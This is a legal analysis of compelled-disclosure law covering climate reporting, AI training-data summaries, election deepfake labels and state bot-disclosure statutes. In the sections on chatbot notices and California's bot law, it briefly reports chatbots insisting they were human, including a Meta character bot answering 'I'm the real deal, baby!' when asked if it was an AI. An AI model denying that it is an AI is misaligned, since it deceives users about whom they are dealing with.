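The Ninth Circuit's November 9, 2026 decision in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez shows most clearly how these rulings affect ordinary business reporting. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report Scope 1 emissions (from sources they own or control) and Scope 2 emissions (from the energy they buy). From 2027, they would also have had to report Scope 3 emissions (from suppliers, customers and others in their value chain). SB 261 required companies with more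 than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

| Required report | Type of speech | Test | Result at the injunction stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2: emissions from the company's own operations and energy | Commercial | Intermediate | Probably valid; the duty stays in force |
| Scope 3: emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Not commercial | Strict | Probably invalid |
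| SB 261: the company's climate-related financial risks | Not commercial | Strict | Probably invalid |

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion treated emissions from a firm's own operations as facts that investors use. She reasoned that the figures work "like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal lower returns. No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes this point as the contrast with earlier cases. California also had evidence from studies that mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

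Scope 3 figures depend on what other people do, so a company can get them only by asking its suppliers and customers or by using industry averages. The majority doubted that either method would be accurate enough to justify the burden when the state could publish its own estimates. It also found the connection to investors' decisions too remote and said the state lacked evidence that reporting would reduce Scope 3 emissions. SB 261 failed for a different reason. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change ought to shape their strategy.

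California had argued that the laws would also correct misleading environmental claims, but the majority held that the record did not support this. If the state had needed to show deception to require any disclosure, the Scope 1 and 2 rules would have failed too. The majority did not decide whether Zauderer applied, because those rules passed the stricter test.

The same division can guide a statute on AI political persuasion. A company can count the election advertisements its own paid tool generated last year, but any figure for the votes that strangers changed with text copied from its model would be as speculative as a Scope 3 estimate. A mandatory essay on how AI persuasion endangers democracy would resemble the reports SB 261 demanded. Drafters should put each of these duties in its own section and add a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the valid parts if the rest falls.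 The Ninth Circuit sent Sanchez back to the trial court to decide whether SB 253 can survive without Scope 3, so California could still lose the reporting rules it successfully defended. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part, and the losing side on each point could seek rehearing or Supreme Court review.

### Training data and algorithmic prices

The next ruling of this kind will come in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. The law requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, their size and the dates of collection. Judge Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, reasoning that the summaries help people choose between models and decide how far to rely on them. In his order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he rejected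 xAI's claim that the state was trying to influence the company's models' political views. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the statute. Some buyers may use the summaries to avoid a model they think is politically slanted, and Bernal thought they were entitled to.

He was inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial but still declined to use Zauderer, because the Supreme Court has seldom applied it beyond misleading advertising. By his account, xAI itself had named Zauderer as the right standard, so he held the state to a stricter test than the company had requested. His caution is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley phone ruling, which bound him and involved no deceptive advertisement.

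On appeal, xAI argues for strict scrutiny. It says that the only interest California asserted in the lower court was "consumer curiosity", and that this cannot justify a compelled disclosure (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). It also says that even a partial account of its sources would help its rivals. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Even the Knight Institute, which exists to defend free speech, supports a relaxed standard for laws that spread accurate information about products (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

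The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends, and the court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). AB 2013 remains in force. Sanchez should help California, because a published panel decision binds later panels and most of the twelve required topics concern the developer's own work. But developers must also disclose whether their datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. For data gathered from the whole internet, the answer depends on other people's rights in a vast number of works, so xAI can compare this requirement to Scope 3 reporting.

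The summaries published so far support arguments on both sides. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. If a few general paragraphs satisfy the duty, the burden is light, but under Central Hudson the state must also show that those paragraphs help consumers.

A 2025 New York law requires a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to print "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside the price. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the sentence was ominous and misleading because stores often use such data to offer discounts. In National Retail Federation v. James, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan applied the lenient Zauderer test and dismissed the case in October 2025. The notice appears only where it is true,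 and it does not tell shoppers that the practice is bad, though they may draw that conclusion themselves. The ruling binds no other court, but it is the closest precedent for a short notice that a machine was used.

### "You are talking to an AI", from a paid chatbot

Suppose a state requires every company that sells a chatbot to tell users that it is an AI when a conversation begins. The notice identifies the product, so it resembles an ingredient label, and it is true whenever the duty applies. It does not address the dispute over whether AI is good for society. It should also survive the narrow reading of Zauderer, because some users mistake chatbots for people. The chatbot characters in the Garcia case allegedly insisted that they were human.

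The company's best objection is that its chatbot's conversations are not commercial. In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), the Supreme Court applied strict review to a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their past collections had gone to charity. The fundraisers were paid, but the Court would not separate the commercial part of their speech from the advocacy intertwined with it. A chatbot that discusses elections with a subscriber combines commercial speech and advocacy in a similar way. The state can answer that its notice describes the service and can appear at the top of the screen, outside the conversation. The state can also cite a footnote in Riley, where the Court wrote that a state may require a fundraiser to disclose that he is a professional.

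The placement of the disclosure will probably matter more than its wording. One line at the start of a conversation barely burdens the company. If the chatbot had to repeat the disclosure in every reply, a company offering fictional characters would argue that the law ruined its product, and the state would need evidence that users forget the disclosure. The same analysis should apply to free chatbots that a company offers to win customers, an assumption also built into AB 2013. A hobbyist who gives a bot away and sells nothing has a stronger argument that no commercial transaction is involved.

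Other notices about a chatbot's politics would be harder to defend, even from a company with paying subscribers.

| Required notice | Why a court might accept it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Our company instructed this chatbot to favour one candidate." | It reports a choice the company made about its own product | The company may claim the answers as its own political speech, which would make the notice a rule about an editor's opinions |
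| "This chatbot's political answers are biased." | Subscribers want to compare models | "Biased" is a contested judgement, as in X Corp. |
| "AI chatbots can change your vote." | It warns of a possible harm | It concerns chatbots in general, and the science is open to dispute |

The notice that an AI system favours a candidate is the most useful one for voters. If a developer avoids it by claiming the system's answers as political speech, its court filing gives the public the same information.

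### "This message is AI propaganda", on a campaign's post

A campaign's post asking people to vote for Rivera is not commercial speech, even if the campaign pays to distribute it, because it does not offer to sell anything. In New York Times v. Sullivan, the newspaper was paid to print an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the ad as commercial speech because it expressed opinions and sought support for a cause. The same reasoning protects a campaign that pays a vendor to run its texting bots. A text asking for a donation is also closer to the advocacy in Riley than to a sale. Voters need accurate information, but that need does not make campaign speech commercial.

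The sentence would fail Zauderer even if the post were commercial. "Propaganda" is an accusation, so it is neither factual nor uncontroversial, and the state would be forcing the campaign to insult its own message. Strict scrutiny would apply, and a court would readily see that the state could instead require a neutral phrase to inform voters or publish its own opinion of the post.

A state might cite Meese v. Keene (1987) in reply. A California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, which federal officials had classed as "political propaganda" under the law on foreign agents. The Supreme Court upheld the classification, partly because Congress had defined the term broadly and neutrally. But the law did not require anyone to put the term on the films, and Congress removed it from the statute in 1995.

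A "Made with AI" label on the same post would avoid the insult, but it would still add a statement to political speech. The state would therefore have to defend it as an election disclaimer, under exacting scrutiny if the court accepted that description. The same applies to requiring a campaign's bot to say "You are talking to an AI."

Zauderer still has a limited role in elections, because it applies to businesses that sell to campaigns. A vendor that offers texting bots is advertising a product, and a state could probably require it to tell the campaign which model it uses and whether it stores voters' replies. That duty would apply to the vendor's sale of the bot, not to what the campaign later says to voters.

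## Using the test for election disclaimers

Courts developed exacting scrutiny for statements about money, especially statements of who paid for an ad. They have not settled whether the test also covers a statement that AI made the ad.

### Why voters may learn who paid

Federal law in the 1970s required candidates and political committees to report their donors' names, and the challengers in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) argued that this invaded the privacy of political association. The Supreme Court agreed that publicity would deter some donors, so it required the government to offer more than a plausible reason. It still upheld the requirement, mainly because voters who know where a candidate's money comes from can better predict whom the candidate will listen to in office. The Court also relied on deterring corruption and enforcing contribution limits, but those reasons carry little weight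 when a group spends independently or campaigns on a ballot measure. It allowed exemptions for groups, such as small dissident parties, that can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals against their donors.

Citizens United v. FEC (2010) applied the same reasoning to notices inside ads. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to promote its hostile film about Hillary Clinton with television spots, some only ten seconds long. Federal law required each spot to name the group responsible, both aloud and in text shown for at least four seconds. The Court struck down the ban on corporate election spending by five votes to four, but upheld the notice requirement by eight to one, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting. It reasoned that disclaimers "do not prevent anyone from speaking" and help voters give "proper weight to different speakers and messages". When the group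 objected that its spots only advertised a film, the Court answered that the notice at least made clear that no candidate or party had paid for them.

A "paid for by" line is compelled speech, but it passes the test because the speaker can still say anything else, as often as it can afford to, and because the line gives voters a fact that the speaker knows and they usually cannot find out before voting.

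The Court made the test harder to pass in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021). California required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors, saying this would help catch fraud, but the evidence showed that investigators hardly ever used the lists to start a case. The Court struck the requirement down for every charity by a vote of six to three. It held that a disclosure law need not be the least restrictive means but must be narrowly tailored to the interest the government asserts. A state can therefore no longer justify collecting information from everyone because some of it might prove useful.

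### Why the anonymous leaflet wins

The Court has protected people who refuse to put their names on political literature. In Talley v. California (1960), it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that banned any handbill without the name and address of the people behind it. Talley's handbills called for a boycott of businesses that would not hire minority workers. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Court called its test exacting scrutiny there too, but it required an "overriding" state interest, which is closer to what lawyers now call strict scrutiny.

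The difference between McIntyre and Citizens United is money. Ohio's law applied to a woman acting alone with leaflets she had written herself, however little she spent. The Court explained that a report of spending reveals less about a person's thoughts than a signed leaflet does, and is less likely to provoke retaliation. The laws that courts uphold mostly apply to organisations that raise and spend above some threshold, and such organisations often have names that reveal nothing. The distinction is imperfect, because a "paid for by" line also puts a name on a message. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in 2004 to a Nevada law requiring names on election literature, but later concluded that Citizens United called for exacting scrutiny of disclaimers.

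Anyone drafting an AI rule has to decide early which of these cases it will resemble. California passed two laws in 2024. AB 2839, since struck down, applied to anyone who distributed a deceptive fake. AB 2355 applies to political committees and requires the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Kohls's lawsuit did not affect AB 2355, and the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) listed it among the laws still on the books. Because AB 2355 covers only committees, California has a much better argument for exacting scrutiny. The fans who made videos for Spencer Pratt look more like McIntyre than like a committee.

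An AI notice does not reveal anyone's identity, so it avoids the risk of retaliation that worried the Court in McIntyre. But the Court also wrote that an author may include or leave out their name, like any other part of a document. A challenger will argue that the same is true of an AI notice.

### How much of an ad a notice may fill

The Ninth Circuit's *No on E v. David Chiu* (2023) is the most detailed appellate decision on disclaimer size. San Francisco voters had approved a rule requiring committees to name their three largest donors on every ad, along with the two largest donors to any of those three that was itself a committee. One small committee had raised $15,000 from three donors, two of them committees, so its notice would have listed seven contributions with amounts. The committee asked for a preliminary injunction but was denied.

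The panel found a substantial relation because the city showed that donors to local committees were often committees with misleading names. The committee argued that an online database would be a more narrowly tailored alternative, but the judges replied that a notice in the ad informs voters better than a record they must look up. The hard question was whether the city's interest justified the actual burden, which the committee's treasurer had measured.

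| Notice | Share of the ad | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal text notice on a ten-second television spot | 40% of the running time | Upheld in Citizens United |
| San Francisco's written list on a video | Up to 33% of the running time, covering 35–51% of the screen while shown | Still enforceable |
| The same list on a five-by-ten-inch print ad | 35% of the space | Still enforceable |
| The same list on a letter-size mailer | 23% of the space | Still enforceable |
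| The same list on a five-by-five-inch print ad | 70% of the space | City promised not to enforce, then exempted ads this small |
| The list read aloud in a 60-second video | 53–55% of the running time | City promised not to enforce |
| The list read aloud in a 15- or 30-second video | 100% of the running time | City promised not to enforce, then exempted ads this short |

Judge Daniel Collins, writing for nine judges who wanted the full court to rehear the case, pointed out that the same court had struck down a health warning filling 20% of soda ads. He objected that soda ads now had more protection than political ads. He also thought that four seconds of text in a ten-second spot did not justify taking over a third of a printed page. He is right, since a viewer can still see and hear the ad while the text is on the screen. The majority answered that voters' interest in knowing who funds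 an ad is stronger than the interest in warning people about soda, and that the record had no evidence that a shorter list would work as well.

In its petition, *No on E v. Chiu* (2024), the committee told the Supreme Court that the appeals courts disagreed, but the Court did not take the case. In a supporting brief, Sherman (2024) argued for two professors that the best available social science finds no meaningful benefit from such donor lists. The First Circuit upheld Rhode Island's requirement that a group list its top five donors in 2021. The Federal Election Commission is more cautious than the Ninth Circuit. Since 2023, it has let online advertisers use a short notice with a link or similar device when the full notice would fill more than a quarter of the ad.

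A four-word AI label would easily be short enough to pass the test. States run into legal problems when they require more. Hawaii's 2024 deepfake law required text as large as the largest on the screen throughout a video, plus a citation to the original footage whenever someone had edited an existing recording.

### A Texas law against false sources

A law can also lose in court even if it asks less of speakers than a disclaimer requirement does. Texas made it a crime to knowingly represent that a campaign communication comes from "a source other than its true source", with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. According to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024), prosecutors charged John Stafford, a Democratic activist, with sending texts in which he posed as Republican candidates. The Texas State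 Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex parte* stressed that the statute only prohibited misnaming a source and did not require anyone to name one.

On September 4, 2024, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, applied strict scrutiny and held the provision unconstitutional in Ex parte Stafford. According to a summary of the ruling by the prosecutors' association TDCAA (2024), the statute did not require the falsehood to be material, covered anonymous and factually accurate messages, and had no exception for people who reposted something on social media. Presiding Judge Keller (2024), in *Ex Parte*, added that it could criminalise parodists and people who use pen names. In the only dissent, Judge Kevin Yeary at the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2024) accused the majority of reading the law far too broadly and never asking whether the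 First Amendment protects its real target.

Yeary had a point about Stafford, whose alleged texts were close to impersonation. But the law was a criminal ban on a type of message, and the court judged it as one. Texas could not use this provision against a campaign whose chatbot posed as its opponent's. A new provision would need a materiality requirement and exceptions for parody and reposts. A rule requiring committees to say who paid for their texts would face the easier test, and a committee that texted under a rival's name would violate the rule.

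### Whether "made with AI" serves the same interest

The argument for extending exacting scrutiny starts from the states' point that voters treat a recording as evidence. A viewer of the crayon ad has more need to know that Talarico never gave that monologue than to know who sponsored the ad. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Los Angeles Times that it is much harder for a candidate to deny an event people have apparently seen than to rebut an accusation. He conceded that labels are imperfect but thought them the least restrictive remedy. The Ninth Circuit's reason for preferring notices to databases also supports his position, because someone who believes a clip has no reason to check it.

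However, the interest in Buckley was in knowing who stands behind a message, and an AI label does not disclose that. Rivera's campaign and a Russian bot operator would carry identical labels. The label also does not show whether an ad is truthful, since an AI-made stock image of a handshake gets one and a real clip cut to reverse its meaning does not. In McIntyre the Court said that the "simple interest in providing voters with additional relevant information" could not justify making a writer add statements she would rather omit. If it could, a state might also require ads to mention actors, stock photographs and speechwriters.

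The label may also lose the advertiser votes, as Adam Kuckuk of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) warned Vermont lawmakers in testimony (Kuckuk (2025)). States will answer that donors' names lose votes too, and that the Court accepted this in Citizens United. But a voter who trusts an ad less because an oil company paid for it is using the information as the law intended, while one who distrusts an accurate ad because software drew the background has made a false inference, prompted by the state's notice.

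Both sides' arguments depend on which ads must carry the notice. If the law covers only realistic scenes of a real person doing something she did not do, a notice about how the ad was made is also a notice about whether its evidence is genuine. Such a law has a good claim to exacting scrutiny, unlike one that requires a label on every use of AI. Even the narrow law has a wording problem. "Made with AI" is neutral but leaves open whether the scene happened, while "This event did not occur" tells voters what they need to know but makes the advertiser discredit its own ad.

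Judges have said less about election disclaimers than the number of rulings suggests. In California, Judge Mendez first thought a narrow label might survive and later applied strict scrutiny to labels on parody. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) excerpts Judge Shanlyn Park's January 30, 2026 order against Hawaii's law. Park treated the label as a way to avoid a ban and applied strict scrutiny to the ban. Hawaii's lawyers did not deny that alternatives existed, but they denied that those alternatives would work as well. The state's own expert's main reservation about voter education was its cost, and Park held that a state may not restrict speech to save money. The excerpted passages do not consider whether a label requirement on its own would have survived.

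Montana's law had the same structure, although *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) described it as a law requiring disclosures. "No deepfakes without a label" and "label your deepfakes" require the same thing of an advertiser, but a court deciding which test to apply may treat them differently, because the first penalizes the message and the second penalizes only the missing notice. Drafters should choose the second version and enforce it with modest civil fines.

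A New Mexico case may provide the first clear answer. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, represented by the legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), sued in August 2026 over HB 182. The law requires an AI disclaimer year-round on flyers, social media posts and memes, with fines of up to $20,000, according to ADF's *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* (2026). Distributing unlabelled fakes within 90 days of an election is a separate crime, which requires knowledge and an intent to mislead voters. Satire is exempt from that crime only if it carries the label, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, ADF (2026) describes the whole scheme as a ban on unlabelled speech and asks for strict scrutiny. The state would probably find these rules easier to defend against a political committee than against a satirist. The case was still on the State Ethics Commission's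 list of significant matters on October 5 (Farris (2026), in *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases*).

### State notice laws in late 2026

Twenty-nine states had election deepfake laws in effect in August 2026, and courts had permanently blocked the laws of two others, California and Hawaii, according to NCSL figures in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Montana still counts among the 29 because the September order there protects only the people who sued. The count leaves out California's committee-ad law. The number grew quickly in the first half of 2026, when Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont all enacted laws, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

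Axios lists Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as states that prohibit deepfakes outright, which leaves 26 that require notices. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon as a state that prohibits them, although Oregon's 2024 act requires a disclosure. The notice laws differ most in what triggers the requirement.

| Trigger | Example | AI stock footage of a handshake | Fabricated speech by a rival |
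|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI in a political ad | Tennessee's HB 1513 | Covered | Covered |
| AI generated or substantially altered the ad | California's AB 2355, for committees | Probably covered | Covered |
| Realistic depiction of a person doing something she did not do | Hawaii's Act 191, struck down | Not covered | Covered |
| Knowingly false depiction, with intent to mislead voters | New Mexico's criminal provision | Not covered | Covered if the state proves intent |

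Tennessee's trigger, which State and Federal Communications (2026) describes as covering ads made even partly with generative AI, is the easiest to apply because nobody has to decide what would fool a reasonable viewer. But it is also the hardest to reconcile with the tailoring that Americans for Prosperity requires. The state would put labels on many harmless ads to reach a few deceptive ones, and voters who see the label everywhere may stop noticing it.

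Most states that limit their laws to a period before an election use 90 days. Colorado's law applies from 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election, and Texas's ban covers the 30 days before an election. The laws usually exempt satire, news organisations and platforms. A law that applies only to fakes a reasonable person would believe excludes obvious jokes even without a satire exemption. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that broadcasters often have to warn viewers when they report on a recording of doubtful authenticity. In most states the candidate shown in a fake can sue its sponsor, while Maryland leaves enforcement to the state.

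Some legislatures ask for much more than a label. Colorado requires the ad's metadata (information stored inside the file) to record which tool made the deepfake and when. Utah asks for details such as the creator's identity and how the creator edited the material, Axios reports. The creator's name would tell voters something about the source, which brings Utah's rule closer to the disclosure rules upheld in Buckley. But when the rule applies to a person posting alone, it is also closer to the Ohio rule that the Supreme Court struck down.

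### What the FEC and FCC did

In 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a national rule applying the ban on misrepresenting a rival candidate to deceptive AI ads. The commission declined in September 2024 and issued only a statement that the existing ban applies whatever technology is used. In spring 2025 it lost the quorum it needs to make rules.

In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring broadcasters and cable and satellite companies to ask whether political ads contained AI-generated content, and to disclose any such content on air and in their public files. The rule would not have banned any ads or covered online ones. The chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) objected that the FCC was intruding on his agency's jurisdiction. Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal as an FCC commissioner, became FCC chairman in January 2025, and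 the FCC has not adopted the rule.

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocalls, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A campaign therefore needs voters' consent before it calls their mobile phones with a cloned voice. The ruling does not depend on what the voice says, so it raises fewer First Amendment problems than a notice rule for political ads. It does not require AI labels on television ads.

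Shapanka concluded in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns, their vendors and AI developers still had to work with outdated rules written for other problems. Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027.

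## Reading and defending a bot-disclosure statute

California regulated automated accounts that try to win votes several years before most states legislated on deepfakes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) is a bot-disclosure statute, a law requiring an automated account or chatbot to carry a notice that it is not human. It took effect in July 2019 and was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The chapter, sections 17940 to 17943 of the state's Business and Professions Code, takes up less than a page.

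### What California has to prove

California's definition of a bot covers an online account that runs automatically, if "substantially all" of what it does or publishes is "not the result of a person". The chapter also defines "person" to include corporations and associations. Read literally, the definition would never cover a campaign committee's bot, because its posts result from the committee. A court would reject a reading that leaves the statute with no effect, but it would still have to decide how much human involvement takes an account outside the definition. ABTL (2019), a business trial lawyers' association, gives the example of a customer-service account that an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. With campaign texting bots, a person usually only starts the exchange, so "substantially all" of a long conversation is still automated.

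The bot must also operate "online", which the chapter limits to public-facing websites and applications. Small websites count. ABTL read the law as covering only platforms with at least ten million users, but that figure appears in the definition of "online platform", a term that matters only for an exemption. An ordinary text message may not count, because it travels over the phone network into a private thread. If text messages are excluded, the statute does not cover the bots that campaigns used most visibly in 2026.

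The state must then prove three layers of intent. The person using the bot must intend to mislead someone about its artificial identity, must do so to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and must aim the deception at a sale or at influencing "a vote in an election". Suppose a bot posing as a nurse in Fresno writes, accurately, that Rivera voted against a hospital bill. The bot has misled readers about being a nurse but arguably not about the content. The state would answer that "I am a nurse" is also content. That answer is plausible, and if courts rejected it, a bot could pose as anyone as long as it told the truth about politics.

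The phrase "influence a vote" is broader than urging a vote, so it covers attacks as well as endorsements, and it applies all year. It probably doesn't cover a bot that argues against data centers when no related measure is on a ballot.

Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot escapes liability. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot communicates with, but the chapter does not specify its wording, type size or timing. This avoids the oversized label that hurt California's AB 2839, but it may also allow a notice that the bot then contradicts. When *WIRED* reporters asked Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi, whether it was an AI, it replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" A line under its name disclosed that AI generated the messages, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) recounts. If Max had been arguing for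 a candidate, California would have had to persuade a court that a notice cannot be reasonably designed to inform people if the bot denies it in the next message.

Meta might not have needed the notice, because the chapter imposes no duty on "service providers of online platforms" and counts any website or application with ten million monthly US users as an online platform. Legislators presumably wanted to spare social networks from policing other people's bots, but the exemption as written also covers a network's own chatbots and any general-purpose assistant with enough users.

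The chapter does not specify an enforcer or a fine. Perkins Coie explains that penalties of up to $2,500 per violation come through the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law concerns business practices, and a Senate analysis of the original bill, posted by EFF (2018), describes its main remedies as court orders to stop a practice and return people's money or property. These remedies suit deceived customers better than deceived voters, who have no money to recover. It is also not clear that a volunteer running a bot is engaged in business.

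The best-known claim under the statute was commercial. In 2022, customers of the weight-loss app Noom alleged that the human coaches it had promised were bots. The case, which included other claims of deception, ended in a settlement valued at $56 million, according to Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting With a* (2024). No reported decision appears to resolve whether the California law is constitutional, and no official appears to have enforced its election clause. New Jersey's law seems equally untested, so neither side in a future case can cite a ruling on a political bot.

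### How other states wrote the duty

New Jersey's legislators started from California's wording, including its layered intent requirements, which appear in an earlier text of their bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ A4563*. They removed those requirements before the governor signed the bill in January 2020. The enacted law, the New Jersey Legislature's *Notification relative to communication, interaction when using a bot* (2023), requires notice at the outset from anyone who uses an online bot to sell or advertise real estate or goods, or "to solicit support for any candidate, party or public question". A campaign's lawyer could easily miss the political coverage, because DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes the law as limited to sales and advertising.

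The phrase "solicit support" causes a constitutional problem that California avoided. Read literally, it requires a notice from a bot that urges a yes vote on a school bond but not from one that only attacks the bond. A challenger would call that viewpoint discrimination. New Jersey would have to argue that opposing a question means soliciting support for the "no" side. That reading is fair for ballot questions but strained for a bot that attacks Rivera without mentioning her opponent.

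Most newer laws cover only commerce or companionship. Maine's disclosure duty, in *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10*, applies when a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer, and requires no proof of the seller's intent. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) notes that regulators enforced all the state chatbot laws then in effect, and that California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, was the first to expressly let injured users sue. SB 243 took effect in January 2026.

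| Law | Trigger | Speaker covered | Elections covered? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Using a bot with intent to mislead about its identity and deceive about content | Any person, but not providers of large platforms | Yes, if the aim is to influence a vote | None in the chapter; up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law |
| New Jersey | Using a bot to sell, advertise or solicit political support | Any person | Yes, with no intent element | In the Assembly's version of the bill, $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
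| Utah | A consumer asks whether she is dealing with AI; some licensed professionals must disclose unasked | Sellers and regulated professionals | No | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer | Anyone engaged in trade | No | Liability under the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| California, SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot | The chatbot's operator | Not specifically | Private suits for actual or statutory damages |
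| New York, companion law | Offering a companion chatbot | The chatbot's operator | Not specifically | Civil penalties sought by the state |

The New Jersey fines come from a statement by the New Jersey Assembly Democrats before the bill's final amendments.

In 2025, California's legislature considered dropping the intent element from the state's own bot-disclosure law. AB 410 would have required every bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to disclose itself in its first message, answer truthfully when asked, and never mislead anyone about being a bot. It would also have let prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation and removed the exemption for platforms. Microsoft supported the bill and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a Senate committee shelved it on August 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

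### The challenge

A campaign challenging California's law would begin with the way it bans a kind of communication and then exempts people who add a notice. Hawaii wrote its deepfake law the same way, and Judge Park applied strict scrutiny to the ban. A Texas law that made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message failed strict scrutiny even though, like California's, it required intent.

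The next argument is that the law is content-based, because the same automated account may pose as a human when it discusses films. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, the leading academic critique, explain that the state therefore cannot defend the required notice as a reasonable limit on the time, place or manner of speech, since such limits must be content-neutral. Reed v. Town of Gilbert used the example of a law that banned sound trucks only for political messages. A bot law confined to sales and elections is content-based in the same way, so the state must defend it as compelled speech, on a subject where First Amendment protection is strongest.

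Lamo and Calo also doubt that a notice fixes the harm. Political bots do much of their damage through volume, by inflating a politician's following, pushing a topic onto a trending list or flooding a hashtag until nobody can use it, and labelled bots can do all of this. California's law would hardly have applied to the Russian view-count bots of 2026, which did not converse with anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* adds that badly focused labelling laws may silence the people they are supposed to protect.

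Their most original objection concerns enforcement. They imagine an anonymous account that posts eccentric criticism of a local politician. The politician, who is up for re-election, suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor, who can find out only by pursuing whoever runs the account. If it is a bot, she learns the operator's name in order to bring charges, and if it is a person, he has to come forward to prove it. A law that requires only bots to identify themselves can therefore expose a human critic, who under McIntyre had a right to stay anonymous. In 2019 Lamo and Calo thought a suspect could often clear himself by holding a conversation, but that test is no longer reliable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) cites a study in which most of 1,000 participants could not tell a bot's social media posts from a person's.

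### The state's defence

California can reply that the required statement is one short fact, which the speaker knows and the reader often cannot discover. The statement does not name anyone or change the bot's argument. The law requires it only from people who intend to deceive voters, so it does not cover an artist whose work depends on readers wondering whether an account is human. Lamo and Calo worry about such artists, citing the account @MagicRealismBot, but their worry applies to laws that cover all bots.

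A bot notice also serves an interest closer to the one in Buckley v. Valeo than a "made with AI" label on an ad does. Like a "paid for by" line, it concerns the source of a message. It tells voters that what looks like a neighbour who has changed her mind about Rivera is a bot. California therefore has a respectable argument for exacting scrutiny. The state can defend the commercial half of the law under the easier tests for product information.

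The Assembly committee defended AB 410 with a weaker precedent, the Second Circuit's 2018 decision in Citizens United v. Schneiderman, which described disclosure rules as routinely upheld. That decision approved New York's demand for charities' donor lists, and the Supreme Court later rejected the same kind of demand in Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta. A brief would do better to rely on Citizens United v. FEC and on Doe v. Reed (2010), in which the Court rejected a facial challenge to a Washington law that made the names on referendum petitions public.

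A state defending a bot-disclosure statute may find its most useful support in what critics of such laws concede. Lamo and Calo accept that narrow rules for marketing or electioneering bots would probably survive a facial challenge if they did not discriminate by viewpoint. They object to laws that cover every bot and to enforcement that has not been thought through. EFF, a digital-rights group, similarly distinguished the across-the-board duty it opposed in AB 410 from one aimed at deceptive bots.

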